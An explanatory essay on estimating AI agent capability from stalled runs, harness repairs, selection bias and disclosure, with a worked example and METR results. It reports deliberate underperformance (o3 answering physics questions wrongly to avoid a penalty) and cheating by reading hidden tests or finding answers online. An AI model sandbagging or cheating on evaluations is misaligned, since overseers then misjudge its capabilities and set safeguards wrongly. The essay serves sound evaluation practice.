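Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 200 tasks. The agent solves 90, quits 50 early, and gets stuck in a loop on 30. On the other 30, it gives a wrong answer after using nearly all its budget. The measured score is 45%.

The evaluator has already developed two general repairs on separate practice tasks. When an agent submits with more than half its budget left, the harness now shows the agent its remaining budget and prompts it to check its work. When an agent repeats a failed call, the harness keeps the record and adds a message that the call has failed before. Neither message contains information about how to solve a task.

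The evaluator restores each of the 80 stalled runs to a point shortly before the stall and resumes it twice, once with the repair and once without:

| Original outcome | Runs | Solved when resumed unchanged | Solved when resumed with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit early | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Loop | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Total stalled | 80 | 14 | 26 |

If $S$ is the number of original successes, $U$ and $R$ are the numbers solved without and with the repair, and $N$ is the total number of runs, then

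$$\frac{S+U}{N} = \frac{90+14}{200} = 52\% \qquad\qquad \frac{S+R}{N} = \frac{90+26}{200} = 58\%$$

The score rose by 13 points after the repair, but a second chance alone would have added 7 of those points. The repair itself added 6 points, 5 from the early quits and 1 from the loops. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the repair's effect is about 1 to 11 points, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the repair helped but can't say precisely how much.

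Counting every stall as a success would give 170 out of 200, or 85%. METR's guidelines allow this for spurious failures, and it saves a lot of work, but here it would credit the model with 54 tasks that it failed even after the repair. The 85% figure is still useful as an upper limit on the score that fixing these stalls could produce, though the model might be capable of more, since fine-tuning or better tools might also correct some of the 30 wrong answers.

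The 58% figure combines first attempts with second ones. A rough estimate for a single attempt in the repaired harness is 45% plus the repair's 6 points, or 51%. The evaluator can check this by rerunning all 200 tasks with both repairs, which would also show whether the new messages disrupt runs that used to succeed.

A developer might have promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 50% of these tasks. The measured score would fall below that threshold, and the repaired score would fall slightly above it. Which estimate matters more depends on the threat. An attacker who gets only one attempt is closer to the 51% estimate. An attacker who can retry freely and recognize a success may do better than 58%, because the evaluator retried only the stalled runs.

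The estimate also assumes that the model tries to succeed once the obstacle is gone. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for performing too well. A reminder about unused budget wouldn't fix deliberate underperformance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends checking for this by fine-tuning the model on the tested skill, on the grounds that a model probably couldn't resist such training without a sudden jump in ability.

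### How an estimate can come out too high

A repair can do part of the task for the agent. If the evaluator resumes a stalled run with the message "the error is in the date parser", a later success partly reflects the evaluator's debugging. METR's guidelines sensibly treat a failure as spurious if it can be fixed with text that would help on every task, such as an explanation of how the tools work. If the agent needs a hint that applies only to one task, the failure is real. By this test, the instructions in *ClawsBench* are fair if they explain the workspace, but wouldn't be if they listed the steps of particular tasks.

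An evaluator may want to test a model with hints from an expert, since some attackers are experts. The score then measures what the model and the expert can do together and shouldn't be presented as what the model can do alone.

Tuning the harness on the test tasks has a similar effect. An engineer who reads every failed run and adds a rule for each will eventually write rules that help only on those tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning sign of this. An evaluator with no untouched tasks left can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to new ones.

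Harness choice can change scores substantially, by up to 28 points on GAIA, so it is reasonable to try several. But reporting only the best score biases the estimate upward. Suppose ten equally good harnesses would each solve 50% of 100 tasks on average, and rerunning one changes the outcome on 13% of the tasks from success to failure or the reverse. The best of the ten will score about 54% by luck. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing a harness on the development set and reporting its score on the test set.

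Choosing the best harness separately for each task inflates the estimate much more than choosing one harness for all tasks. If each of ten harnesses has a 30% chance of solving a task and their results are independent, at least one will succeed 97% of the time. METR made a similar calculation to see how long a time horizon its tasks could measure. An imaginary agent that matched the best result on every task had a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR called the 10-hour figure significantly biased upward and didn't believe anyone could build an agent that came close to it with one attempt per task.

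Reviewing only the failed runs also biases the result. The reviewer will find correct answers that the grader rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted, so every correction raises the score. METR acknowledged this problem when it removed the seven faulty tasks. Reviewing a random sample of successes with the same care would reveal errors that inflate the score.

Some successes come from cheating, such as reading the hidden tests or finding the answers online. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed 14 cases in 385 runs, and counting them as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The problem had become much worse by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol:

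| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting those runs as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly. METR also believes the harness's prompts and the task wording can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who adds an instruction never to give up should therefore check whether the extra successes are honest.

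Evaluators also need strict rules for rejecting successes, because a developer could make a model look less capable by calling many of its successes spurious. METR recommends that evaluators who suspect a flaw in a task change and rerun it only if there is a clear bug or if people who try it again find it significantly easier than before.

### What a report must disclose

Because so many choices affect the estimate, a single percentage isn't enough for a reader to judge it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* asks developers to document their elicitation work and submit both the report and the transcripts to independent review. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability at a range of computing budgets and comparing models at matched budgets. For an estimate that includes stalls, a report should give at least the following:

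- The exact model and harness versions, the reasoning setting, the prompts and tools, and every limit, including which limits the agent could see.
- The number of runs that ended in success, a wrong answer, a premature quit, a loop, a cutoff or a crash, with the rule for each label and the results of any human checks.
- Every repair, why the evaluator classed the failure as fixable, and whether the idea came from development or test tasks.
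- The original score, the score after unchanged reruns and the score after repairs, with their uncertainty. In the worked example, these are 45%, 52% and 58%.
- How many harnesses the evaluator tried, how the evaluator chose among them, and how the score changed with the budget and with each round of repairs.
- The number of suspected cheating runs and the score under each way of treating them.
- What access and assurances the developer provided, which of its statements the evaluator verified, and whether it could block or change the report.

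METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the last item belongs on the list. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result. It also said OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

In its 2024 guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team might still try a hundred ideas and find one that works, so METR suggests checking the declaration later by having another team try to beat the score. If that team quickly succeeds with a simple change to the harness, the first estimate was too low, and the size of the improvement can help set the safety margin for the next evaluation.
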